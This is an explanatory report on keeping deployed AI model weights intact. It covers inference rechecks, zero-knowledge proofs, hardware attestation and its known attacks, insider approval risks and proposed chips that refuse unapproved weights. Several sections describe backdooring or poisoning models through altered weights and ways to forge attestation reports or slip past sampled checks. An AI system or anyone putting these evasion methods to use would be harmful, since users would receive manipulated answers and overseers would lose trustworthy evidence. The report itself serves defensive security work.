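A company can also check the model's answers for changes. It sends a sample of past requests to a separate, well-guarded server that holds the approved weights, then compares the results with the original answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed to catch an intruder who smuggles stolen weights out in a model's answers. The same comparison can also reveal a weight swap, an altered library or an ordinary bug, since all of these can change the output.

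The two servers won't always produce identical text, even with the same weights. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the trusted server has to use the same *seed*, the number that determines the random choices. Rounding also causes differences. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. All the later text may then differ.

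The trusted server reads the original answer instead of writing its own, and estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token. A few differences are normal where two tokens were nearly tied, but many unlikely tokens suggest that something has changed. Rinberg and colleagues describe related work in which a method called Token-DiFR used this approach. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits.

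Another method, TOPLOC, compares some of the model's internal values. It can confirm that those values fit the text, but a dishonest server could write any text and then compute matching values.

Recomputing an answer takes fairly little compute because a GPU can process a finished answer all at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this is 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it token by token. If a company rechecks 1% of its requests, that should add 0.1% to 0.3% to its computing work, not counting what it takes to secure the trusted server.

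Backdoors are harder to detect this way, because the trusted server can detect one only if it rechecks a request that contains the trigger. If the server rechecks 1% of requests at random, an attacker who uses the backdoor 50 times has about a 60% chance of avoiding every recheck. Hashing the weights can detect the change even if no rechecked request contains the trigger.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and the Hollow-LLM attack

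A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular calculation without revealing the weights. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short value that, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. For each answer it wants to prove, it then produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment without having to trust the server's hardware. If a bit flip or an intruder has changed the weights in a way that alters the answer, the company can't produce a valid proof for that answer.

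Producing the proofs is very slow. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a system called zkLLM that takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Rinberg and colleagues say that models of about this kind generally need hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 500 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than a day. A company could prove a few answers after sending them, but it couldn't make every user wait for a proof.

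A valid proof also says nothing about whether the committed weights are the approved ones. Gong and colleagues show how a dishonest provider could exploit this to charge for a large model while running a small one. Each layer of a typical language model adds something to its input:

output = *x* + F(*x*)

If the weights that compute F are all zero, F(*x*) is zero and the layer passes *x* along unchanged. The provider could add 48 such layers to a 32-layer model and advertise it as an 80-layer model. It would commit to the weights of all 80 layers but run only the first 32 when answering users. The answers would be the same, so every proof would be valid. The provider could also make the model look wider by storing several copies of the same internal values.

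This attack depends on the provider choosing the weights before anyone has approved them. Gong and colleagues exclude cases in which the verifier ties the proof to known reference weights. An AI company could do this by having its approvers compute the commitment from the tested weights and sign both it and the reference hash. An intruder who later swapped the weights could then produce valid proofs only for answers that the approved model would have given.

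## Attackers with physical access, firmware control or signing authority

An intruder who can't alter the weights unnoticed may still forge the evidence about them or get the wrong weights approved, so whether a protection works depends on who is attacking. The table below orders attackers roughly by how much access they have. Its entries apply when measured software hashes the weights and a router or key service refuses servers whose reports fail. GPU confidential computing always runs alongside a confidential virtual machine, so the last column lists only what the GPU protection adds.

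| Attacker | TPM | Confidential virtual machine | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who overwrites stored weights | Records the new hash and can withhold a key | Measured software refuses or reports the new weights | Nothing, because the GPU accepts any weights the virtual machine sends |
| Intruder who has taken over the serving software | Little, because changes in memory leave the registers as they were | Nothing, because the intruder is inside the protected memory | Nothing, because the GPU takes its commands from that software |
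| Cloud administrator who controls the host | Records what booted but misses later changes in memory. Whoever runs the hypervisor can forge an ordinary virtual TPM's records | Blocks or detects changes to memory, but can't prevent a shutdown | Blocks or detects changes to the weights on their way to the GPU and in its memory |
| Firmware attacker | Records altered firmware, unless the attacker controls the code that takes the first measurement | Tolerates altered server firmware, but fails if the processor's own security firmware has a serious flaw | Rejects GPU firmware without NVIDIA's signature, but fails if signed firmware has a serious flaw |
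| Person with physical access | Keeps its keys inside the chip, but can receive false measurements over exposed wires | No guarantee from AMD or Intel against equipment on the memory connection | Makes GPU memory harder to probe, but a false server can borrow a genuine GPU's report |
| Insider who may approve models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hardware vendor | Nothing, because the maker can certify a false TPM | Nothing, because the maker can certify a false processor | Nothing, because NVIDIA can sign malicious firmware |

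The cloud administrator's row has exceptions. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on servers with eight B300 GPUs, the host still runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs. Encryption should stop the host from altering traffic between the GPUs, but the host can still interrupt it.

Processor flaws can also give the administrator more power. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) lists StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026 that affects AMD chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5. StackWarp lets a malicious host divert programs or corrupt data inside a protected virtual machine. AMD fixes such flaws with updates that carry a higher version number, so a verifier can reject unpatched machines by requiring the new number.

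### Management controllers

Most servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server manufacturers use. NVIDIA's researchers wrote nine working exploits, including one that ran the attacker's code on the controller during a login attempt, before the controller had checked any password.

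The researchers used the controller to change the server's start-up settings and obtain a command line on its operating system without a password. They also switched off secure boot by writing to the flash chip that holds the server's firmware and settings. AMI has since patched the flaws.

Switching off secure boot would not by itself defeat the checks on the weights. Measured boot records the change, so a key service can refuse to release keys to the server. A confidential virtual machine has its own boot firmware, which the launch measurement covers.

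But the flash chip usually also holds the firmware that takes the first measurement. An attacker who replaced that firmware could have the new version send approved hashes to the TPM, which would sign them as usual. Processor makers offer a safeguard against this, in which the processor checks the firmware's signature before running it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that most motherboard manufacturers leave AMD's version of the safeguard unconfigured. An AI company that buys thousands of servers can insist that manufacturers configure it. NVIDIA also advises customers to keep the controllers on an isolated network and watch them for unexpected firmware changes.

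### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such access could do to a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as joint work with NVIDIA. 何's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026) reports that the researchers altered a model's weights remotely. In one case, the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

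*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the parts Eclypsium considers exposed: software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and the devices that move data in and out. The easiest target is the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also warns of subtler changes, such as a bias towards insecure code.

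A hash checked at start-up would miss a later change to the running model. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium sells firmware security and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so each has a reason for its emphasis, but both claims can be true. The demonstration is a good argument for switching on protections such as NVIDIA's confidential mode, but it isn't evidence that those protections fail.

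### Forging AMD's reports without opening the server

Shen and Qin's own attack goes further, because it breaks the evidence that a verifier relies on. AMD expected that attackers would sometimes find flaws in its security processor's firmware, so it designed the signing keys to limit the damage. Each chip holds a root secret. To get the secret for firmware version *v*, which can be any number from 0 to 255, the chip hashes the root secret repeatedly:

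secret for version *v* = H^(255 − *v*)(root secret)

The exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. The chip then hashes the result further and derives its signing key from the output.

Suppose an attacker breaks version 10 and obtains its secret, which is the root secret hashed 245 times. The attacker can hash it once more to get the secret for version 9, but getting the secret for version 11 would require undoing a hash, which is infeasible. A verifier that accepts only version 11 or later is therefore safe, provided the root secret never leaks.

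Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They exploited a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the secret but had not properly blocked writes, which let them recover it. An attacker with the root secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so installing the latest update doesn't help.

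The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash chip, but doesn't have to open the server. Shen and Qin rewrote the chip through the management controller, and NVIDIA's exploits gave access to the same kind of controller over a network.

AMD said it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the older flaw. This reply is unconvincing because the flawed start-up code is part of the chip and can't be changed, and the versioned keys were supposed to protect users from this sort of old flaw. A company can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan processors.

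### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025, three research projects showed that physical attacks on confidential computing were much cheaper than most people had assumed. All three used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

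| Attack | Equipment | Memory and processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4; Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon | Attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older system for protecting single programs |
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | DDR4; Intel processors with SGX and AMD processors with SEV-SNP | The ability to read and write SGX memory, and a way round earlier fixes |
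| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | DDR5; Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD's Zen 5 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and a signing key from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The figures for WireTap come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and the list of Intel processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, reports the device's cost.

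WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic between processor and memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program stores a number from 0 to 15 at some address, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of all sixteen values there can recognise each one later without the encryption key. Intel's earlier design for personal computers changed the encrypted value with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this feature so that its servers could protect up to a terabyte.

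Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor lets them use. Intel and AMD's fixes for a similar earlier attack, BadRAM, check for such duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM evades this check by creating the duplicates after startup.

TEE.fail requires changes to the host's operating system as well as an interposer. The researchers made these changes to steer the data they wanted towards the one memory channel they could observe. The attacker therefore needs both physical access to the server and administrator rights on it. This is a real obstacle in a well-run data centre, but not for someone attacking their own server.

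### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked prompt

Unmitigated Risk also lists TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a protected Intel virtual machine by watching how the tokenizer used the processor's cache. This is a serious breach of users' confidentiality, but it doesn't change the weights or the model's answers, and the machine's reports remain true.

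With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make false reports:

1. The attacker loads a malicious model on an ordinary server with no protection.
2. They write a report that contains the approved launch measurement, which they can copy from any genuine report.
3. They add the verifier's nonce and a public key of their own, and sign the report with the stolen key.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature and an approved measurement, so the router sends the server users' requests.

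Every check that relies on the report now passes. If the approved measurement includes the root hash of the weights, as with Modelwrap, the false server reports that hash too. Tying the evidence to the connection defeats a relay attack but not this one, because the attacker can put the right value into the report before signing it.

The damage also extends beyond the machine attacked. Chuang and colleagues took the key from an Intel server that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports on any computer, without further access to the server. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another machine as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. Normally, the measured software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's report comes from the GPU it is using, but the false server doesn't run that software.

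An attacker trying to swap an AI company's weights this way must still place the false server where it will receive requests. A key service that accepts the forged report would make this easier by releasing the keys a server needs to join the network.

### Attacks on a TPM's connection

A separate TPM chip exchanges data with the processor over a few wires on the motherboard. Someone who attaches a probe to these wires can read a sealed secret as the TPM releases it. The TPM standard lets software encrypt this exchange, but many systems don't encrypt it.

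An attacker who wants to swap the model's weights gains more from resetting the TPM than from reading its traffic. On some machines, the attacker can reset the TPM alone while the server keeps running. This clears the TPM's registers, and the attacker's software can then extend them with the hashes of approved software. The TPM then signs a false record, even though its signing key never leaves the chip.

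A TPM built into the processor avoids the exposed wires but can still be attacked. Shen and Qin cite an attack on AMD's consumer processors that disturbed the power supply to get at the built-in TPM's secrets. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack on TPM attestation that needed no physical access.

### The vendors' exclusions and RAND's security levels

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) takes the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM. It says that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it explained this limit in 2021.

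Designers deliberately excluded physical attacks from the threat model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards designs with very low overhead, even if that makes them less resistant to physical attacks. The cloud operator therefore has to guard the hardware. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) adds that an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether anyone is guarding it, because the report identifies the platform but not its surroundings.

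RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Level 3 should withstand criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. At levels 4 and 5, RAND requires physical protection for the hardware that handles the weights. The levels concern theft, but physical protection matters just as much for integrity, since an attacker could also use physical access to extract an attestation key.

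To reach those levels with processors whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, a company has to add physical protection itself or get it from the data centre's operator. Buyers can easily miss this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a separate guide, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 attacks contradict that claim for the server processors discussed here.

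### Patches, revocation and guarded machines

Updates can fix some of these problems. Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM but doesn't stop an interposer that only reads. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel told them that no update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors.

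If a key leaks, the vendor can revoke its certificate, but this can be slow. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, vulnerable Intel platforms stayed trusted for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A company that keeps its own list of accepted machines can remove a compromised one immediately. But somebody first has to notice the theft, and a device that only reads memory traffic leaves the server's reports unchanged. One warning sign would be the same chip identity appearing on two servers at once.

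Physical security is the main defence until the hardware changes. Locked rooms, cameras and inspections make it harder to install an interposer. The operator can also separate roles, so the technicians who open servers have no administrator rights and the administrators never enter the building. A state could still recruit one person in each role, but that is harder than recruiting one person with both kinds of access.

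The verifier then needs to know that a report comes from a guarded machine. *TEE Anchor* does this with a certificate for each processor. When a company installs a server, it signs the processor's unique identity. The verifier later compares that identity with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a server in an attacker's garage fails the comparison, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds in the researchers' tests. Several other schemes aim at the same result:

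| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a certificate for the machine's TPM | Confidential virtual machines tied to a TPM |
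| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm designs |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft format for these endorsements. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which is slower because a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a quote.

None of these schemes helps if an attacker extracts a key from one of the company's own servers, because that server's identity is on the approved list. The theft could happen before delivery. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting the relevant secrets when a server arrives. On Intel's support forum, Elod asked whether re-provisioning, followed by an inspection and a physical lock, would ensure that nobody had taken the key beforehand. A company should settle that question with its supplier before relying on the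 server.

IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, ran programs inside a sealed enclosure and automatically erased its keys if someone opened the enclosure, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A similar enclosure around a GPU server could erase the server's keys before an attacker attached an interposer. But a GPU server would be harder to seal, because it needs far more power and cooling than a security module and technicians have to replace its failed parts. A false alarm would also take an expensive machine out of service.

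### Insiders who can approve a model

An insider who can sign reference hashes without a co-signer doesn't need any of these attacks. They can sign the hash of a backdoored model, and the servers will load it and correctly report a match. If the new manifest also withdraws the previous, good version, the servers won't load it.

Requiring several signatures makes this much less likely. Suppose a company has five approvers, and each has an independent 2% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their key. If any one of them can approve a model, the chance that an attacker can do so is:

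1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If the company requires three signatures, at least three of the five have to fail. The chance falls to about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000.

The real improvement is smaller, because the failures aren't independent. If all five approvers use the same signing software, an attacker who compromises it can show them a harmless model's test results while they sign a malicious model's hash. An executive may also be able to pressure several of them at once. Different teams should hold the keys, use separately managed computers and have the authority to refuse to sign. At least one approver could rerun some of the safety tests on the exact files the manifest lists.

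The rule also has to cover more than the manifest. An employee who can't approve a model alone may still be able to approve a loader that skips the hash check, change the key service's policy or sign new values for the TPM. Someone else may be able to change how many signatures the company requires. An attacker will look for any of these actions that one person can take alone.

Requiring more signatures also slows the company down. If it needs three signatures from five approvers, it can't release or restore a model when three of them are unavailable. Adding approvers reduces that risk but gives an attacker more people to recruit.

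### The hardware vendor

Every attestation report depends on the company that made the chip. According to *TEE Anchor*, the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, and certifies the key on that basis. Someone with enough access at AMD or Intel could therefore certify a machine that doesn't exist, as could a thief who stole the vendor's secrets or a government that forced the vendor to cooperate. NVIDIA is in a similar position with its GPUs, because its signature determines which firmware they run.

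An AI company can make forgery harder by requiring evidence from several sources, such as the processor's report, a quote from another manufacturer's TPM and a certificate that the company itself issued for that server. A vendor's employee who forged only the processor's report would then fail. These checks don't protect against a deliberate flaw in the processor, since the processor runs the software that hashes the weights. To look for such a flaw, the company could use AMD processors in some servers and Intel processors in others, and compare the servers' answers to the same requests.

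## Which parts are existing engineering and which need research

Banerjee's fourth claim is that most of the problem is already solved, though a hardware-enforced mechanism may need new research. "Solved" could mean that somebody has published a design, or that a company could buy the parts and switch them on next month. The second meaning is more useful to a company, so a part counts as engineering here only if a documented system already does it at the scale an AI company needs and against the attacker the company has in mind. Otherwise it counts as research.

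The table is for a model of several hundred gigabytes running on thousands of servers. Except in the last row, the attacker controls the host's software but can't approve models alone or open the servers.

| Part | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the model's files | Engineering | NVIDIA signs all the models in its public catalogue |
| Measured boot | Engineering, if the servers are alike | AWS and Meta offer or use it in production, but many manufacturers don't publish the expected firmware values |
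| Checks as the weights load | Engineering | Modelwrap has handled a 554-gigabyte model, and Meta's servers refuse files that fail |
| Key release | Engineering | AWS's key service already compares measurements; the company still has to control who can change the policy |
| GPU protection in one server | Engineering on recent NVIDIA chips | Eight protected B200s lost little speed when well configured |
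| Clusters of many machines | Between the two | NVIDIA sells a protected rack of 72 GPUs, but traffic between separately protected servers still takes a slow route |
| Integrity of weights in GPU memory | Research | A firewall keeps the host out, but no documented system rechecks a large model's weights while it answers |
| Resistance to physical attack | Research | AMD and Intel exclude it, so the company has to guard the building |

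By this test, Banerjee is about right. We already have the parts that stop an intruder from overwriting a stored model. The open problems arise after the weights leave storage or involve a stronger attacker.

These verdicts depend on the attacker, though. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels. The requirements are meant for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could extract an attestation key with cheap equipment, and measured boot, key release and GPU protection would then all rely on reports that might be false. Only the verdict on signing would still hold, and it depends on how well the company guards its signing keys.

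Some problems fit neither category. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) separates problems with known solutions, problems that need buy-in and effort, and problems with no settled design. (A TEE, or *trusted execution environment*, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.) The missing firmware values belong in the second group because supplying them requires no new research, but manufacturers have to decide to publish them.

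### An accelerator that refuses unapproved weights

On the strongest reading of the proposal, the GPU itself would refuse to run weights without an approved hash. Today's NVIDIA GPUs accept whatever the virtual machine sends them. A chip that refused might work like this:

1. The chip stores the public key of whoever approves models.
2. It receives a signed manifest with the model's root hash and version number, and checks the signature.
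3. It hashes each block of weights as the block arrives and checks it against the root hash.
4. It puts approved blocks in a region of memory that programs can read but not change.
5. It runs only programs that take their weights from that region.

The last step is the hardest because a GPU multiplies grids of numbers, and the hardware doesn't distinguish weights from the user's text. An attacker could load the approved model, send a malicious model's weights as ordinary input data, and run a program that uses those weights instead. The chip therefore has to control which programs run as well as which weights are loaded.

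Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to run only signed code. They note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, code verification and memory isolation depend on the main processor's protected environment. They also warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations to do something nobody approved. They are concerned about theft, but the same method could feed the wrong numbers into an approved multiplication. One remedy they suggest is to merge many small GPU programs into a few large, verified ones. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would make the serving code harder to write.

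The closest research design is *Ascend-CC* (2024), for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It assumes that the attacker controls the host and its driver, and so could add, remove or reorder the accelerator's tasks. Before running a model, a processor on the accelerator checks the order of the tasks and decrypts their programs one at a time, comparing each with its authentication tag. It decrypts the weights in the accelerator's memory only if every check succeeds. These checks reject altered packages and confirm that the model's owner prepared the package, but an owner can package any model, so the design would still need a list of approved hashes.

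The idea of letting users verify a model's hash dates back to at least 2020, when *MGX* described a secure accelerator whose attestation would cover the hash of the weights. NVIDIA's attestation reports still don't include that hash. Software on phones can already refuse tampered models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone AI, describes MMGuard, which checks a model's hash when an Android app starts and, if the check fails, aborts before the model produces any output. An attacker who can modify the app can remove the check, which is the reason to put it in hardware.

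### Changes to memory and firmware

Steps 3 and 4 check the weights once, as they arrive. To catch a later bit flip, the chip would have to check them whenever it read them from memory. The chip reads nearly all of a language model's weights for every token, so the check has to add very little overhead.

*SILK* (2026) proposes hiding the check inside the weights. It adjusts the lowest, least important bits of four-bit weights so that each group of weights carries its own authentication data. The quantisation step picks the least harmful adjustments and compensates for them elsewhere. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. For a model with half a billion weights, the check added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a scheme with separate tags, but the checking circuit was 28% larger.

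These figures are promising, but they assume a chip that reads four bytes per clock cycle, while an H100 reads around 2,000. The method also changes the weights, so a company would have to test and approve the new ones.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for small accelerators in consumer devices, encrypts the weights but doesn't yet authenticate them. Someone who can write to the memory could therefore flip encrypted bits and corrupt the model without being detected. The paper lists as future work a Merkle tree check that would halt the transfer on a mismatch.

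A separate device could enforce the rule instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, which sits between the chip and everything else and monitors all data and instructions that pass. In principle it could hash the weights on the way in, but it would have to identify which data were weights unless it also controlled the programs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofits and redesigned chips.

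*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the *secure weight module*, a more radical device, eighth on its research agenda. The module would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a few permitted commands. This would remove the problem of telling weights from data, because nobody could send the module an arbitrary program. But it would be a new kind of computer, and Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that companies have to engage chip makers while the architecture can still be changed.

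### Chips limited to particular models

Gloria Z's post, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not necessarily reflecting MIRI's views, considers the extreme case of a chip with one model's weights fused into the metal. Nobody could update the model or load a different one, and each model would need its own manufacturing run. Gloria Z concludes that this is unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because companies release models often and move computing power between them as demand changes. As a compromise, the post suggests a flexible chip on which nobody can run the wrong software undetected, which is roughly what attestation offers now.

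A chip with a changeable list of approved hashes falls between these two, and in ordinary use the list would be long and change often. A company that serves 20 models, each in three precisions, needs 60 root hashes, not counting adapters. If the company splits a model across eight GPUs, the Merkle tree lets each chip check its own blocks against the shared root, as long as the split follows the block boundaries. But if 1,000 customers have their own adapters and retrain them weekly, somebody has to approve 1,000 files a week. The company would probably let an automated service sign them, and an intruder who took over that service could change the model's behaviour while the base weights still matched their approved hash.

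To prevent rollback attacks, the chip also has to store the highest version it has accepted in a counter that keeps its value when power is lost.

### Who holds the approving key

If the chip maker held the key, it would have to approve every release by every customer, and a thief who reached its signing system could approve a weight swap anywhere. A regulator could hold the key for other purposes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread through a chip, each of which stops working unless an outside authoriser keeps renewing its licence. Each circuit sends the authoriser a fresh random number, receives a licence valid only for that number, and counts down with every operation. Because the circuits are spread out, an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. The licence covers use of the chip, not a particular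 model, but the key's holder could still shut the service down by withholding licences.

The AI company itself is the natural holder of the key that protects against weight swaps, with several people required to sign. Changing the key is difficult to secure. Cloud providers rent the same GPU to one customer after another, so each new customer must be able to install a key, and an intruder who can trigger that process can install their own. The chip could erase its memory whenever the key changes and include the current key in its attestation report, but a router would have to check the report and refuse a chip with the wrong key. Enforcement would then depend on a verifier outside the server, as it does with Modelwrap.

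An accelerator that refuses unapproved weights would provide useful protection against flaws in the virtual machine's software, but it would not remove the need for a verifier. Its added benefit is smaller than it first appears because existing load-time checks already stop most of the same attacks, and a company could spend years waiting for such a chip.

### PAL\*M: certifying how a model was made

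A hash identifies a model but gives no information about its quality. *Property attestation* is meant to certify a fact about the model, such as its score on a test or the checkpoint it came from, without revealing the weights.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a framework for this on an Intel server with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. To certify a quantised model, it works as follows:

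1. Measured code in the protected virtual machine loads the original weights and settings and hashes them.
2. It quantises the model and hashes the result.
3. It collects the GPU's attestation report.
4. It puts the name of the operation, a challenge from the requester and the hashes into the processor's own report, which the hardware signs.

A verifier can then confirm that the second set of weights came from the first. This would help with compilers that don't produce the same file twice, because the company would no longer have to check a conversion by repeating it. The same method can link a model's hash to a benchmark score, and a verifier can join several certificates into a chain.

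Training data posed a harder problem. Large datasets stay on a disk that the host controls, and training programs read the records in random order. A hash taken beforehand would miss later changes, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order, as a TPM register does. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a *multiset hash*, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With a toy prime of 11 and records that hash to 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If the host replaces the record that hashes to 7 with one that hashes to 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5. Each record's hash also covers its position in the dataset, so the host can't supply one record in place of another undetected.

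The cost depends on how much computing there is to spread it over:

| Operation | Without certificate | With certificate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model, data in memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.2% |
| Quantising the same model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| A chat session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| A single answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
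| Preparing a dataset read from disk | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report a headline overhead of under 11% for common operations. This is lower than the chat figure in the table partly because they divide the added time by the total time, while the table divides it by the time without a certificate. A single answer takes three times as long with a certificate, mainly because the program rehashes all the weights, which took 27 seconds. A production service could avoid this by hashing them once at start-up.

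Chantasantitam and colleagues checked an abstract model of the protocol with a program called Tamarin. The protocol passed under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks and timing leaks and treat the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit. The largest AI model they used fitted easily on one GPU, so by the test above, applying the protocol to a model that needs a whole server is still research.

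### Attestable Audit: certifying a secret model's test results

Outsiders can't inspect the weights as a company's own approvers can, so a published reference hash lets them confirm only that the same secret model is running each day. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for them to learn more, even if they distrust the company.

The company gives its secret weights to an auditing program in a protected environment. The program's code is public, so anyone can compute its expected measurement. The auditing program hashes the weights, runs a set of tests, and issues a hardware-signed certificate with the hash and the results. Later, an open-source serving program hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in its own report. If the two hashes match, the user knows the model answering is the one that got those results. For software, a second certificate links the source code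 to the finished program, so an audit of the code also applies to what the server runs.

Imamura describes how to certify a language model's resistance to malicious prompts but did not build that version. The prototype checks a Python script for errors and common security mistakes inside Intel's older SGX system, and produces a signed certificate.

Imamura also points out that a company could run many audits and publish only the good ones. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test by luck, its chance of passing at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The outsiders therefore need to choose the test and its settings in advance, and they should probably fix the number of attempts too. Because stolen attestation keys allow forged certificates, Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the auditing program. If the hardware maker later revokes the firmware version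 behind a certificate, the company must rerun the audit.

Neither system can certify the absence of a backdoor, because a certificate is worth only as much as the test behind it.

### Training, where there is no fixed hash

All of these checks compare weights with a value that somebody approved earlier. During training no such value exists, because each step changes the weights:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

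The *gradient* measures how the model's error on the current batch of data would change if each weight increased slightly, so subtracting it from the weights moves them towards a smaller error. The gradient depends on the old weights and the batch, so nobody can know the correct hash of the new weights without performing the training step. A simple hash comparison therefore would not catch an intruder who alters the weights partway through training, and the company would later approve the altered model.

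The main proposal is to make training deterministic, so that the same data, code and starting point always give the same weights. The company would save a checkpoint at intervals and record its hash, along with the order of the data and the random seeds. An auditor with separate machines would pick some intervals at random, rerun them, and compare the final hashes with the recorded ones. Each interval would also have to start from the final weights of the previous one.

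Rerunning five of 100 intervals adds about 5% to the computing bill. If an intruder tampered with ten intervals, the auditor would have a 42% chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 5% chance if the intruder tampered with just one. A single well-made edit may be all the intruder needs, so sampling is more useful for deterring tampering than for guaranteeing that it is caught.

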